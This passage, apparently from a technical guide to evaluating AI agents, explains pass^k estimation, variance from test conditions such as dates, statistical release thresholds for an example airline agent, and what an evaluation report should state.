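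This is weak evidence, because if the date had no effect, about 52 of the 200 same-date pairs would disagree, and chance could easily reduce that to 48. A standard deviation of 20 points would leave about 14 fewer disagreeing pairs than expected, which is roughly three times the typical chance variation. Shuffling each task's results among the dates would give a p-value.

If a date affects all tasks equally, the effect appears in the totals. With 80 trials per date and the repeat variance assumed above, the difference between two dates' totals has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the test can reliably detect only large gaps.

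The estimated variance can be negative when same-date pairs happen to disagree more often than other pairs. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) sets such estimates to zero and identifies them in the results. It explains that a negative value means the design can't separate the feature from noise, so the feature may still have an effect.

### What the ordinary formula estimates in a balanced design

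When a tester spreads a task's trials evenly over several conditions, the trials no longer share one success rate, so the unbiased formula for pass^k estimates a different quantity.

Suppose a task has a success rate of 1.0 in one condition and 0.6 in another, and the tester runs two trials in each. For k = 2, the formula averages over all six pairs of trials. Two pairs have both trials from the same condition, and four have one trial from each.

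| Pair of trials | Chance that both pass | Weight in the formula | Weight with fresh random conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same condition | (1.0² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.68 | 2/6 | 1/2 |
| Different conditions | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 4/6 | 1/2 |
| Weighted average | | 0.627 | 0.640 |

The expected value is 0.627, which is above the balanced score of 0.60 but below both the 0.64 for a user whose condition changes at random and the 0.68 for one who keeps the same condition. With k = 4, the only group contains all four trials, so the formula gives the balanced score of 0.36.

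The remedy is to score same-condition pairs and different-condition pairs separately, then weight the two scores by how often each kind of pair occurs in use. The same-condition pairs give an estimate of 0.68, the different-condition pairs give 0.60, and equal weights give 0.64. In the airline's test, one pair in nine shares a date, but if customers' requests fall on random days of the year, two of them will rarely share one. In that case, the airline should use only the pairs from different dates.

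A tester who wants only the random-condition score can avoid this adjustment by drawing a new condition independently for every trial. Each trial then has the same overall chance of success, and the ordinary formula is unbiased, but some conditions may get few trials by chance.

### A rule for releasing an agent

Once a first test has measured the effect of the date, a release test can use one trial per task at each date. The airline runs the new version on 40 tasks at five dates, for 200 trials, and uses the other 200 trials to rerun the version already in use. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends rerunning the old version because if it also does worse than before, the test itself may have changed.

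Suppose the airline requires a pass^5 of at least 80% on tasks like these. A task counts as a success only if all five trials pass. If the true share of successful tasks were exactly 80%, the chance of 37 or more successes in 40 tasks would be 2.8%, and the chance of 36 or more would be 7.6%. The airline therefore needs at least 37 successes to support its requirement with 95% confidence. The same reasoning in the other direction gives a limit for rejecting the agent.

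| Tasks with five passes | Decision |
|---|---|
| 37 to 40 | Release |
| 28 to 36 | Inconclusive |
| 27 or fewer | Block |

*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same three outcomes and sends inconclusive results to a person. *READY or Not* (2026) also bases its decisions on a one-sided exact bound. It fixes its settings using one set of cases before testing on another.

The rule is strict enough that an agent can meet the requirement and still often fail to qualify. An agent with a true pass^5 of 90% would qualify only 42% of the time. One with a true pass^5 of 95%, which requires a success rate of about 99% on each trial, would qualify 86% of the time. If the airline wants the option of testing more tasks after an inconclusive result, it has to split the 5% error between the two stages. Allotting 2.5% to the first stage raises the limit to 38. The calculation is too optimistic if one bad date can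 make many tasks fail together.

Comparing two observed pass rates often fails to catch a worse version. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a rule that releases a new version unless its pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old one's. The rule released 29% to 42% of the versions that were truly worse. A more careful rule in the same paper released 22% to 35% of them, but it also held back 24% to 49% of versions that had not changed.

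Serious errors need a separate rule. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) sets a pass^k target of 100% for safety rules and gives 95% as an example for ordinary quality. If the grader can't reach a verdict, Song counts the trial as a failure under a safety rule, but excludes it from a quality score and reports it separately. Even if none of the 40 tasks produces a violation, up to 7% of similar tasks could produce one within five trials.

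The airline has to write down all these rules before the first trial. If it then changes the agent, it must repeat the whole test, because the earlier passes came from a different system. Jarmak also warns that τ-bench's results support repeated trials with automatic grading, but don't establish that a company's own release test predicts its agent's performance in production.

### What to report

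An interval is hard to interpret unless the report states which variation it covers. Messing reanalysed 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose published intervals cover only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. Those intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

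*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports the main facts about its test briefly. It names the models used for the agent and the simulated customer. It also reports using 50 corrected airline tasks with five trials each, the unbiased estimator, and intervals computed by resampling whole tasks. It warns that one of its setups isn't comparable with public leaderboards.

For the airline's release test, a full statement could look like this, with invented results.

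| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks (M) | 40 airline tasks, with the version of the task set |
| Trials per task (n) | 5, one at each date |
| k | 5 |
| Estimator | Share of tasks with five passes |
| Result and interval | 38 of 40 (95%), with a one-sided 95% lower bound of 85% for similar tasks |
| Conditions | Dates crossed, customer wording randomised, prompt layout fixed |
| Dates | The five dates in the tasks, any date the provider adds, and the days of the test |
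| Software versions | Model, scaffold, tools, simulated customer and grader, with their settings |
| Crashed runs | Three stopped by a server outage and rerun; one timeout counted as a failure |
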